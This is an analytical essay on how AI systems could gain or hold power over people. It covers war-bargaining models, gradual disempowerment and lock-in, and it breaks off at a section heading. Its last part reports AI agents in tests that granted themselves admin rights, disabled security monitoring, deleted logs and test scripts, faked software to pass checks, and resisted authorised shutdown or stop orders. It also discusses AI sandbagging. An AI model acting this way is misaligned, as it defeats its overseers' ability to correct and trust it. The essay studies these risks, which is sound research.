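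Scholars disagree about how often shifts in power are decisive in causing wars. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but also the political scientist Jack Levy's view that preventive motives are rarely enough on their own to cause one. In Fearon's reading of 1914, which is closer to Levy's view, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to take the risk that it would not.

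### War between AI and humanity

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. The last condition matters because much weaker systems would pose little risk and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. The AI side could be one system, many copies acting together or something like a government, and the war could be a civil war within existing countries.

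Goldstein expects three causes of war to be unusually strong. The first is disagreement about who would win. Nobody can convert a multiple-choice test score into a probability of victory, and there has been no earlier war between AI and people to learn from. People may also be overconfident. Someone who thinks AI systems are tools that could never fight back is in effect putting humanity's chance of victory at 100%, and so sees nothing to bargain about.

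Power shifts are the second cause. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may increasingly improve themselves. In Powell's analysis, sudden gains are the most dangerous. Goldstein adds that some of the most obvious compromises would also shift power. An AI that agrees to an off-switch becomes weaker and has to trust people to keep the rest of the deal. If people instead allow it to improve itself, they have to trust the AI. The commitment problem can therefore affect either side, and an AI that expected to lose its independence could have its own reason to strike first.

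The third cause affects how far a war would spread. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit wars using focal points, obvious stopping places that each expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. Goldstein models the choice as a game. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a side should fight a total war if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so.

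Human enemies can reassure each other because both have cities and civilians to lose. An AI may have neither, and its data centres may be inside human cities. This seems to be the most distinctive part of Goldstein's argument, since it would apply even if both sides knew their chances of winning and those chances never changed.

He proposes remedies that address these causes. War games, better tests of AI abilities and research into how AI systems work would reduce disagreement about the odds. Capping the growth of AI capabilities would reduce power shifts. Developers could create focal points by separating civilian from military AIs, and governments could do so by giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also suggests giving AIs property and contract rights, so that they gain from trade, and a place in democratic institutions, since democracies rarely fight one another.

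Land, money and votes would give AI systems more to lose, but they would also make the systems more powerful, which is the kind of change that people are supposed to fear. Fearon's analysis suggests the opposite remedy. A rising party can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up some sources of its new strength, as European states once did when they let rivals make compensating gains. An AI that wanted peace might accept limits for the same reason, if it could rely on people not to exploit those limits.

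### Preventive war between states

An AI need not take part in a conflict over a power shift. One government might attack a rival because it expected AI to make that rival too strong. The AI would have acquired no power and might not exist yet.

The greatest fear is that AI will give one country the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom described. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that this is likely, because turning AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities) into military dominance may require a larger lead than any country could get. But governments may believe otherwise and act on that belief. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would fight preventive wars over AI, but suggests that the prospect of a rival gaining such an advantage might still push them to the brink of nuclear war. Its precedent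 is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The risk would be especially high if a rival's AIs were visibly improving themselves very fast.

Some strategists want to use this fear. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, under which states would sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The threat of sabotage is meant to prevent a power shift, but carrying it out could start the war that the shift might have caused.

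*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether the United States could instead reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could send costly signals, such as public promises that would damage its reputation if it broke them. It could also offer what the paper calls foreclosure guarantees, which are actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival.

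They describe two obstacles. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial beside the gains from dominance, so an aggressive government could make the promise, wait and then break it. A government's intentions may also change, because its leaders change or because great power tempts them. Both obstacles also apply to an AI's promises. Good behaviour by a weak system is little evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power, and developers may replace the system that made the promise with a new version.

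Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain, and the earlier numbers show why. Suppose a rival has a 0.7 probability of winning today, and thinks there is a 25 percent chance that this will fall to 0.2 and a 75 percent chance that it will stay the same. Waiting is worth 0.25 × 0.28 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 0.62, which is more than the 0.6 it would get by fighting now. Reassurance only has to bring the rival's estimate of the chance of a fall below about 29 percent, not to zero.

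*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely, but that a preventive attack is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If so, the leading power may be more dangerous than the ones behind it, because it has a position to lose.

### Would a secure holder leave people alone?

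A country with a monopoly that rivals are about to break has a lot of power but little security. The argument about power shifts suggests that security makes a powerful party peaceful. An AI with steady odds of 0.8 gets 0.8 from peace and 0.7 from war, and it has no future decline to prevent. This agrees with Saklakov's model, in which an AI that nobody could shut down had no reason to confront anyone unless it could gain more than safety.

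The argument depends on the AI losing something by going to war, and it weakens as the AI becomes stronger. If the AI had a 0.99 chance of winning and would lose only 0.001 by fighting, it would get 0.99 from peace and 0.989 from war. It would still prefer peace, but by so little that a minor dispute or a small error in its estimates could lead it to fight. A secure AI also has less need to fight because people have to accept whatever it offers, which in this example would leave them with 1 percent.

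Security may therefore prevent fighting without protecting anyone's share. It is also hard to reach safely, because an AI must first pass through a period when people can still stop it, and the prospect of it becoming unstoppable would give them a reason to try.

### A peace that gets worse

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) tests the common hope that humans and AI will stay on good terms because they need each other. In its model, the two sides bargain over resources, and bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. If the AI could take land and energy from people after the talks failed, people might be guaranteed less than they had before AI existed. An agreement can therefore be peaceful, waste nothing and satisfy both sides, and still leave people worse off than if AI had never been built.

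Suppose that the AI doesn't care about people at all. Mohseni shows that it will agree to leave them better off than before AI only if:

share of resources people need < AI's dependence on people + damage people could do to it

Dependence is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human work and institutions. Damage is the fraction of its output that people could destroy. If people need a third of all resources to live as well as before, and the AI could produce 80 percent of its output without them, its dependence is 0.2. If people could destroy another 10 percent, the total is 0.3, which is less than the third they need.

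Mohseni assumes that the AI's capability affects this condition indirectly, by changing both terms on the right. More capable systems would depend less on people, and the same sabotage would destroy a smaller fraction of their larger output. Even when the condition holds, an AI that bargains well can push people below their old standard of living. In Mohseni's main illustration, this happens when the AI alone could still produce only about a third of what it could produce with people.

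Once the AI needs nobody and has nothing to fear, people do well only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents this care as the weight, between 0 and 1, that the AI puts on human welfare, with the rest on its own goal. If people again need a third of resources, the weight must be at least 0.34 when the AI's capability is 1, and at least 0.98 when its capability is 100. The exact numbers depend on the units. The increase depends on the AI having insatiable goals, which make extra resources more valuable to it as it grows more capable. Among simulated cases in which the AI was highly independent and had a strong bargaining position, the median required weight was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them.

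The commitment problem arises again in a two-period version of the model, in which people can halt the development of a more powerful AI after the first period. In Mohseni's example, if the AI didn't care about people, they halted development at a loss to both sides in 65 percent of the later situations he considered. With a care weight of 0.8, the figure rose to 86 percent, because the AI had given people such good terms in the first period that they had more to lose. It fell to zero once the weight passed about 0.995. These figures are shares of a grid of assumed values, not probabilities, but they suggest that a mostly friendly AI would not necessarily make the transition calmer.

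Halting also gives capable AIs a reason to hide what they can do. In the model, even an aligned AI hides its abilities if it values being allowed to continue and the drawbacks of doing so are small enough. This is a problem for Goldstein's hope that better measurement would prevent disagreements about strength.

Caring AIs also might not remain typical. If systems that keep more resources spread faster, those that give some to people are at a disadvantage. Uncaring systems will then replace caring ones unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share that caring ones give away. Suppose caring systems give people a third of their resources, and monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and confiscate half of what those systems have. The expected penalty is then a quarter, which is too small to prevent the replacement.

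Mohseni assumes rather than proves that AI will come to need people less, and new kinds of human work could keep it dependent on them. He also accepts that an AI that needs nobody might leave people alone, in which case they would keep what they had. Matthew Barnett has argued that such an AI would have less reason to harm people. His argument is reasonable for an AI with modest goals, but an AI with open-ended goals could make people poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy in ordinary trade.

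None of these losses requires a war, and most don't require power to be shifting at the time. They depend on how much the AI needs people and how much people could hurt it. Mohseni therefore recommends agreeing on binding terms while people still have leverage, since later terms would reflect the AI's greater strength.

### What mass killing by governments suggests

The best evidence of how powerful agents treat people they could destroy comes from governments. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments murdered nearly 170 million people between 1900 and 1987. He concluded that power kills, and that the most absolute governments kill the most. Critics think some of his estimates are too high, but few dispute that totalitarian states did much of the killing. If Rummel is right, the danger comes from holding power that nobody can check.

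Matthew Krain's *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (1997) examined when governments began campaigns to destroy ethnic or political groups between 1948 and 1982. Civil war was the most consistent predictor, and upheaval was a better predictor than the concentration of power. Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to such campaigns. Six factors together distinguished these 35 cases from the rest with 74 percent accuracy. They included the scale of the upheaval, but also whether the government was autocratic.

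Krain's result is more direct evidence than Harff's that transitions are dangerous. Harff compared only countries already in upheaval, so her model can't measure how much safer calm countries are, though it suggests that upheaval is deadlier where power is concentrated. Rummel asked which governments kill the most people overall, while Krain and Harff mainly asked when the killing starts. A government can have the means to kill people for decades but use them only when it feels threatened.

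Counts of deliberate killing also tend to leave out disasters that secure rulers cause through bad policy. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people after the Communist Party had won its civil war and consolidated its rule. It is more like the AI that mismanages a power grid than like a war.

An AI that people could still shut down would in some ways be like a ruler facing a revolt. It would have a position to lose and limited time to protect it, so the findings about upheaval have some bearing on it. But hatred and ideology drive many human massacres, and an AI might have neither. Even at the height of their power, human rulers also need soldiers to obey them, farmers to feed them and officials to collect taxes, which gives them a reason to keep most of their subjects alive. The closest precedent Mohseni offers for a party that nobody needs any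 longer is the decline of horses and mules in the United States. Their number fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, although no one had gone to war with them.

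## Can power that was never seized be catastrophic?

Horses and mules lost their place when tractors made their work unnecessary. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that something similar could happen to people. Economies, cultures and governments serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. If AI did the work instead, these systems could keep running while doing less and less for people, even if no AI had ever tried to seize power.

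### How societies could stop needing people

When Kulveit and colleagues wrote their paper, consumer spending made up about 70 percent of the US economy, and about 60 percent of national output went to labour. People can buy coffee because they earn money, and they earn money because someone needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to harder ones. AI that can do nearly all mental work would leave workers far fewer tasks to move to.

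Competition would push managers to hand over decisions as well as labour to AI. A firm that waits for a person to approve every investment will probably lose to one that doesn't. Fewer people will train for a job they expect AI to take, so employers will have even more reason to use AI for it.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich through shares or a basic income, but most economic activity comes to serve ends other than theirs. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Measured economic growth could be high in both cases.

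Culture has also depended on people. Customs and ideologies spread from person to person, and those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how destructive they could become. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read, an ideology could keep spreading however badly it harmed its human believers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example of machine-friendly culture in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, the conversations entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

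Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A state that lives off its citizens' work has more reason to educate and listen to them than one that lives off oil revenue. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and the crowd can overthrow the government. Automated police, better surveillance and taxes on AI profits would weaken all of these restraints. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

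Oil states are reasonable evidence that rulers listen less to citizens when they don't need tax revenue. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, which suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence on taxes that helped create them. But Norwegians still do most of the country's work, so we can't learn from Norway what happens when a state needs almost nobody.

The argument also assumes that institutions now serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions this assumption. If institutions already ignore many people, those people have less to lose to AI, but there is also less reason to expect the institutions to correct the problem.

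### Why one loss leads to another

A government could respond to lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the government has to provide for people where the economy fails to. Regulating culture has the same drawback, since a state with enough power to protect people from manipulative AI content could also decide what they read.

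The economy, culture and government also do not correct each other automatically. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. Companies that replace their workers with AI would have more money for such campaigns, and successful campaigns would bring them even more.

Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar cycle inside government. Public outrage focused on a few issues makes human deliberation look inefficient, so officials delegate more to AI. People then get less practice at governing and become less able to challenge the AI systems that govern for them. They keep their votes and official titles but have little influence over decisions.

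### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this kind of decline is too smooth to be likely. He objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better, and that they treat the public as onlookers. He expects people who lose their work or autonomy to AI to organise against those whose livelihoods depend on it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, writers in the United States went on strike for rules on the use of AI.

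He also doubts that the decline would be the same everywhere, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently. Fear of advanced AI might transform politics before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity" and thinks it could redirect or even stop the technology's development.

*Gradual Disempowerment* already contained some answers to Jedlička. Companies could use their wealth to weaken opposition, and automated security forces could stop a revolt before it became dangerous. A country that held back on AI might protect its citizens' influence but fall behind economically, so the strongest economies would be those where people mattered least. Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues give possible conflict too little attention, which is fair, since they say little about how a struggle over AI would unfold.

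But Jedlička's examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He accepts that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. A strike only hurts an employer who needs the strikers, so workers would have to win while they were still useful, perhaps before most of them saw the danger. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual path for years before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. His critique gives good reason to doubt a uniform worldwide decline, but less reason to expect that people will keep their power.

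*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* focuses instead on who would own everything. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they did earn wages, competition between copies might drive their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Most people might lose their influence, but a few owners and officials would keep theirs. If alignment had succeeded, those few would have truthful AI advisers, and it is hard to see why they would compete so fiercely that they too lost control. The post's rough guess is that everyone losing power to aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

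Owning capital doesn't always preserve power. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost influence to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs were human, so the example shows that today's owners could lose influence, but not that AI systems would replace them.

The post constructs a scenario in which everyone loses. About twenty AI companies compete in several parts of the world, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. The models don't seek power, but they are slightly misaligned, and customers prefer the ones that flatter them. People start to excuse AI systems that spend resources on their own worthless projects. Those who object use less AI, so they own a shrinking share of the economy.

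This version requires AI to remain slightly misaligned for years. According to the post, that is doubtful because people could set millions of AI systems to work on the problem. The post also argues that people can deal with a gradual danger better once it has begun. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful about waiting, because the institutions that would have to respond are the ones losing their connection to human interests.

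### What people would lose

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. He writes about AI systems that seize power, but all three could happen even if no AI seized power.

Domination means being under someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach has power over the players without dominating them, because they consent to it and the coach uses it for their benefit. Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a good life, including the ability to get food and shelter or form friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation.

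Bales mostly leaves aside how bad each of these would be. If a catastrophe means extinction or the permanent loss of humans' ability to steer their own future, then complete and permanent disenfranchisement is one by definition. Incapacitation that affected everyone and never ended would be one too, since people who can't feed themselves can't steer their future. A famine in one country would be terrible but not a catastrophe in this sense. Domination is harder to classify. People under a power holder that never interferes can still farm, argue and make plans, so domination seems to make a catastrophe possible without being one itself.

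Disenfranchisement also makes extinction more likely. As Bales points out, people who care about humanity's survival now make many of the important decisions, and disenfranchisement would remove this protection.

Bales also imagines humans keeping most of the Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People would have no say in most of what happened, yet their own society might flourish. He counts this as disenfranchisement but leaves open whether people would really be disempowered. Someone who thinks humanity should one day settle the galaxy would consider this an immense loss, but someone who mainly wants people to govern themselves might not mind.

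His distinction between power *over* others and power *to* do things limits the case against holding power, because an AI can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing any. People lose power only if something else is also true, for instance if they compete with the AI for scarce land or can no longer manage without it.

### When the system in charge makes a mistake

An AI system running something vital, such as the power grid, could accidentally cause a national disaster, but a global catastrophe would require failure on a far larger scale. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that errors may spread if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure.

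Suppose ten regions each use an AI system to plan their food supply, and each system has a 1 percent chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten systems fail in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten regions use the same model and any failure hits all of them at once, that chance is 1 percent. The added danger comes from how many people rely on the same model, since no system has gained any authority or become more likely to fail.

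Even then, most disasters would leave survivors who could rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction must also explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail, because people live in many different places and conditions. This makes accidents under delegated authority a less convincing route to extinction than to mass death. Such accidents become more dangerous if people have also lost the skills and equipment needed to recover.

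Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, limit and interrupt them. The gap can widen without danger if existing safeguards have enough margin, but it may also be too wide already, so a system could be unsafe long after its power had stopped growing.

### Fixing goals for good

A mistake is worse if nobody can correct it. "Lock-in" happens when an arrangement becomes so hard to change that it may last indefinitely, even if nobody defends it. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. An Act of Parliament settled Britain's dispute over gauges in 1846, and in the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. Changing the gauge later means rebuilding track and trains, so an early decision can last for generations. Jedlička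 expects early choices about how AI systems are trained and governed to have lasting effects too.

A secure AI could create a stronger lock-in, because it could resist even people who were willing to accept the downsides of change. Bostrom lists keeping one's final goals unaltered as a convergent goal, and an AI that people could not threaten could keep its goals for as long as it lasted. The harm would then come from holding power, and it would grow over the years even if the AI never acquired more.

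An AI's goals would not have to be bad at the start for its power to become catastrophic. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match people's goals now, from dynamic alignment, in which the AI's goals keep matching as people change their minds. An AI that kept the values of the British Parliament of 1800 would have gone on protecting the slave trade after Parliament banned it in 1807. Earlier regimes with terrible values eventually lost wars, ran out of money or faced officials who no longer believed in them. A regime that depended on no one could avoid most of these problems.

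An AI might not be able to preserve its goals so well. It could misunderstand them, change them while improving itself, or lose control to a rival. But even a regime that lasted only a few generations could destroy people's chance of recovering.

### People who command obedient AI

Dynamic alignment, in which an AI always follows its controllers' current wishes, avoids fixing today's values in place but also makes the AI easier to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider artificial general intelligence that surpasses people at virtually all mental work. It might disempower humanity if it is misaligned, but if it does what a small group wants, that group might subjugate everyone else.

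Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that whether alignment leads to misuse depends on whose goals the AI serves. An AI aligned only with its developers gives no weight to anyone else's interests, but one aligned with every being that matters morally has no outsiders to exploit. Between these extremes, they expect a trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse that depends on the methods developers use.

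One way to make an AI system more controllable is to train it on people's ratings of its answers. Another, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity, for example to make it more or less honest. Developers can use either method to make a model refuse harmful requests, and later to undo the refusals. A little additional training can remove restrictions that took much longer to add. Without such methods, a would-be dictator might find a powerful AI too unpredictable to use.

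Giving an AI a firm goal of resisting misuse might help, because a highly capable system could often succeed. But safety researchers also want people to be able to correct an AI's goals, and anyone who can correct them can also redirect them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung place more hope in governance. Slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and making companies liable for harm could reduce misuse without making misalignment more likely.

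A group that used its AI to overthrow a government would be seizing power, although the AI would only be its instrument. But the most dangerous step might come earlier and look innocent. Developers who lawfully trained an obedient superhuman AI would hold enormous power as soon as the training succeeded, before they had decided how to use it. An elected government with such an AI could cancel the next election and stay in office forever, without needing soldiers or officials to cooperate.

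A permanent human dictatorship would not be disenfranchisement in Bales's sense, because a human would still be directing civilisation. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call such an outcome a catastrophe, and it is hard to see why it would be less catastrophic for anyone but the dictator than rule by a machine with similar policies.

### Is unchecked power a wrong in itself?

On the republican view of freedom in political philosophy, people are unfree if the humans or machines in charge could abuse their position, even if they never do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone but could interfere at any time.

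As Hamilton (2025) explains in *Digital Domination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere at will, and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. For Pettit, freedom requires that doors be open and that there be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little or no penalty. A master's slaves will probably try to keep him happy, so his power affects what they do even if he never uses it. Hamilton sees a mild version of this effect in online advertising, where a man shopping for an engagement ring may hide his browsing so that advertisements don't spoil the surprise, although no one has told him to.

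The usual reply is that a benevolent and constrained holder of power harms nobody. Pettit wouldn't say that a constrained holder dominates anyone, because it can't interfere with impunity. He calls the ability to hold the powerful to account "antipower", and people who have it are free even under a strong government. The two sides therefore disagree only about a holder that is benevolent but unconstrained.

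Some philosophers think that living under such a holder could be acceptable. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, considers the objection that a friendly superintelligent AI would treat us like pets, and suggests that being dominated by it might not be so bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a serious mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. It compares leaving big decisions to people with leaving them to a ten-year-old. But children grow up and take charge of their own lives, which people under a permanent AI guardian might never do.

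Another objection is that a machine can't dominate anyone. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that rule by algorithm might reduce domination, since algorithms have no will and remove much of the need for officials' discretion. This may be true of a program that applies published rules on bank loans, provided customers can challenge the people who run it. The argument is less persuasive for an AI that plans and pursues goals, because such an AI has something much closer to a will.

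Even someone who rejects the republican view has reason to worry about a benevolent but unconstrained holder of power, because the benevolence has to last. Suppose the holder's goals have a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing for the worse each year. The chance of such a change is almost 10 percent within a century and 63 percent within a thousand years. If people can take the power back, they may suffer only one bad year, but otherwise many more may follow.

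Whether unused power can be a catastrophe therefore depends on what "steering" means. Suppose people make all their own decisions, but only because an AI that could overrule them has always chosen not to. Republicans would say these people have lost control of their future and that, if this can't be undone, the catastrophe has already happened. Everyone else would say it hasn't happened yet and may never happen. The second view better fits how people use the word "catastrophe", which usually implies that somebody's life has become much worse. But the republican view explains why people might reasonably refuse the arrangement even if they trusted the AI.

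### Did nobody take anything?

Some actors do acquire power during a gradual disempowerment. A company that lobbies to weaken the rules on AI, for example, is acquiring power in the ordinary sense. AI systems may do a little of this too. Kulveit and colleagues quote a warning by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that training can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence. Thousands of systems might each gain slightly more access or money than anyone intended, without cooperating or aiming to control the world.

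Other cases are harder to classify. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* points out that an adviser's own answers affect how quickly its user stops questioning it. An adviser that simply gives good answers is not trying to gain influence. But suppose its developers test ten versions and keep the one that users rely on most. After several rounds, they may have a system that is very good at making people dependent on it, though neither they nor the system intended this.

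People also hand over power gradually. A hospital lets an AI arrange its appointments, then order its medicines, then decide whom to treat first. Each decision may be sensible, and the manager who makes it may be free to refuse. But nobody agrees to the combined result, and a hospital that always refuses may lose its funding to one that doesn't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that even in armed forces, such losses of control may be too subtle to detect until people have given up their authority.

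Sometimes power shifts without an identifiable handover. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against independent AI systems. These teams can drive out people who work alone by working faster, even if their work reflects human values less well. Human values then have less influence over the economy, although a human still holds every job.

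So power does change hands, and someone who believes that catastrophe comes from changes in power can point to this. The view needs some adjustment, because the change consists mostly of what people do. It also has trouble with people born after the change. They never had any power to hand over or lose, but if they can't influence their future, they are as disempowered as their grandparents, and the arrangement they were born into is what harms them.

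Handing over authority need not do lasting harm. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people lose every realistic way of restoring their influence, which may happen long after the handover. Suppose a transport ministry puts an AI in charge of the railways but keeps its old signallers on call, so that the ministry could take back control within a week. The signallers gradually retire, and nobody trains replacements. When the last one leaves, the AI controls the same trains as before, but the ministry can no longer run them without it.

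## What have AI systems been observed to do?

By observing real systems, we can learn how AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, behave when a task is hard and doing something off-limits would help. We can't learn much about the kind of dependence in which a country hands its railways to an AI and forgets how to run them, because no country has done this yet.

Most of this evidence is new. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found no public examples of misaligned power-seeking by an AI system. The reasons to expect it were mainly conceptual arguments and theorems, and one researcher told Hadshar that existing systems were probably not goal-directed enough to seek power. By late 2026, researchers had built tests to measure power-seeking, and AI agents from at least two leading companies had broken into other organisations'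 computers.

### Testing models as system administrators

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven language models a Linux computer to look after. Each model worked through ten tasks in a row, such as finding and stopping the program using the most processor time. The models had enough access to finish every task, but extra access would have made some tasks easier. If a model created a read-only account as instructed and also gave itself permanent administrator rights, that counted as power-seeking.

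The benchmark covers five kinds of behaviour. The table gives the average score for each, as judged by another AI model, and the stage of power it mainly concerns. Specialised judges scored each kind separately, so the scores do not add up to an overall rate.

| Behaviour | Example | Average score | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Changing its own off-switch | 0.34% | Retaining |
| Increased autonomy | Giving itself administrator rights | 0.27% | Acquiring |
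| Resource acquisition | Diverting computing power from other programs | 0.87% | Acquiring |
| Environment modification | Disabling security monitoring | 2.38% | Either |
| Strategic concealment | Deleting the record of its commands | 0.25% | Either |

Overall, the judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed about 40 of them, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. Counting only those 40, the rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.6 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because of confusion. The model could see the names of later tasks, guessed what they involved and started on them without instructions.

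Azarm and colleagues tested whether the judge could recognise power-seeking by telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its work beyond the assigned tasks and carry on when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs. This is good evidence that the benchmark catches blatant cases, but weaker evidence about subtle ones, because a model following such orders has no reason to hide what it is doing.

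The researchers also checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had cleared. They found no mistakes and assumed there were none in the rest. But a clean sample of 300, for example, would be compatible with the judge having wrongly cleared about 1 percent of them, which is close to the rate the researchers measured. They had also tuned the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator commands where this was standard practice.

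The results give little support to the idea that these models try to gain power whenever they can. They are less informative about what the models would do over weeks, since each task allowed at most 25 turns. Power-seeking was also more common in longer tasks, occurring in 8.7 percent of those that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0 percent of those that took five or fewer. Even at a rate of 1.4 percent, a company that ran a million such tasks would have about 14,000 cases of power-seeking, though most would probably be minor.

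Cheating on the tests was a clearer problem for some models. After struggling for 15 turns to set up a server, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 deleted the script that tested its work. GPT-5 mini couldn't build a piece of database software, so it wrote a fake version that gave the answers needed to pass the tests. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means following an instruction literally while defeating its purpose. Grok 4 Fast almost never cheated, mainly because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns. It finished at most 43 percent of its tasks, while GPT-5.2 finished up to 75 percent.

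### Refusing to stop

Azarm and colleagues also sent some models a security alert in the middle of a task, ordering them to abandon it. The alert included a code that the models' original instructions had told them to recognise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused them in about 40 percent of runs. Opus argued that an attacker must have stolen the code. GPT-5.2 demanded a signed message, which did not exist in the test.

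The benchmark puts these refusals in a separate category, "resistance to goal modification", so they do not count towards the power-seeking rates. If retaining power includes carrying on after an authorised order to stop, Opus retained power far more often than its corrected rate of 1 percent suggests. Its stated reason was not a wish to survive. The alert arrived as an ordinary user message, and an administrator should be suspicious of a stranger who orders it to drop its work. But a mistaken suspicion hinders the person trying to stop Opus as much as a wish to survive would.

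The threat of termination had no clear effect on power-seeking. In half of the runs, the researchers warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 percent of the tests. The judge flagged 1 percent of tasks when this warning appeared alone and 2 percent when there was no warning at all. Opus sometimes returned to earlier tasks to raise its score and wrote that it wanted to get above 70 percent. The benchmark counts this as self-preservation, but such a threat is also supposed to encourage a model to do its assigned work better.

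In 2025, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research ran the best-known experiments on shutdown. Its researchers gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown program so that they could finish the problems. Over more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, the results varied greatly with the model and the wording of the prompt. One model interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials even when explicitly told not to.

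Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade then tried clearer instructions of its own, which reduced resistance in many models but did not eliminate it.

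The reply is convincing for the models that complied once the instructions were clear. The behaviour could still cause harm, because people often give conflicting instructions. But the experiments do not show that models value their own survival, and only a few maths problems were at stake.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

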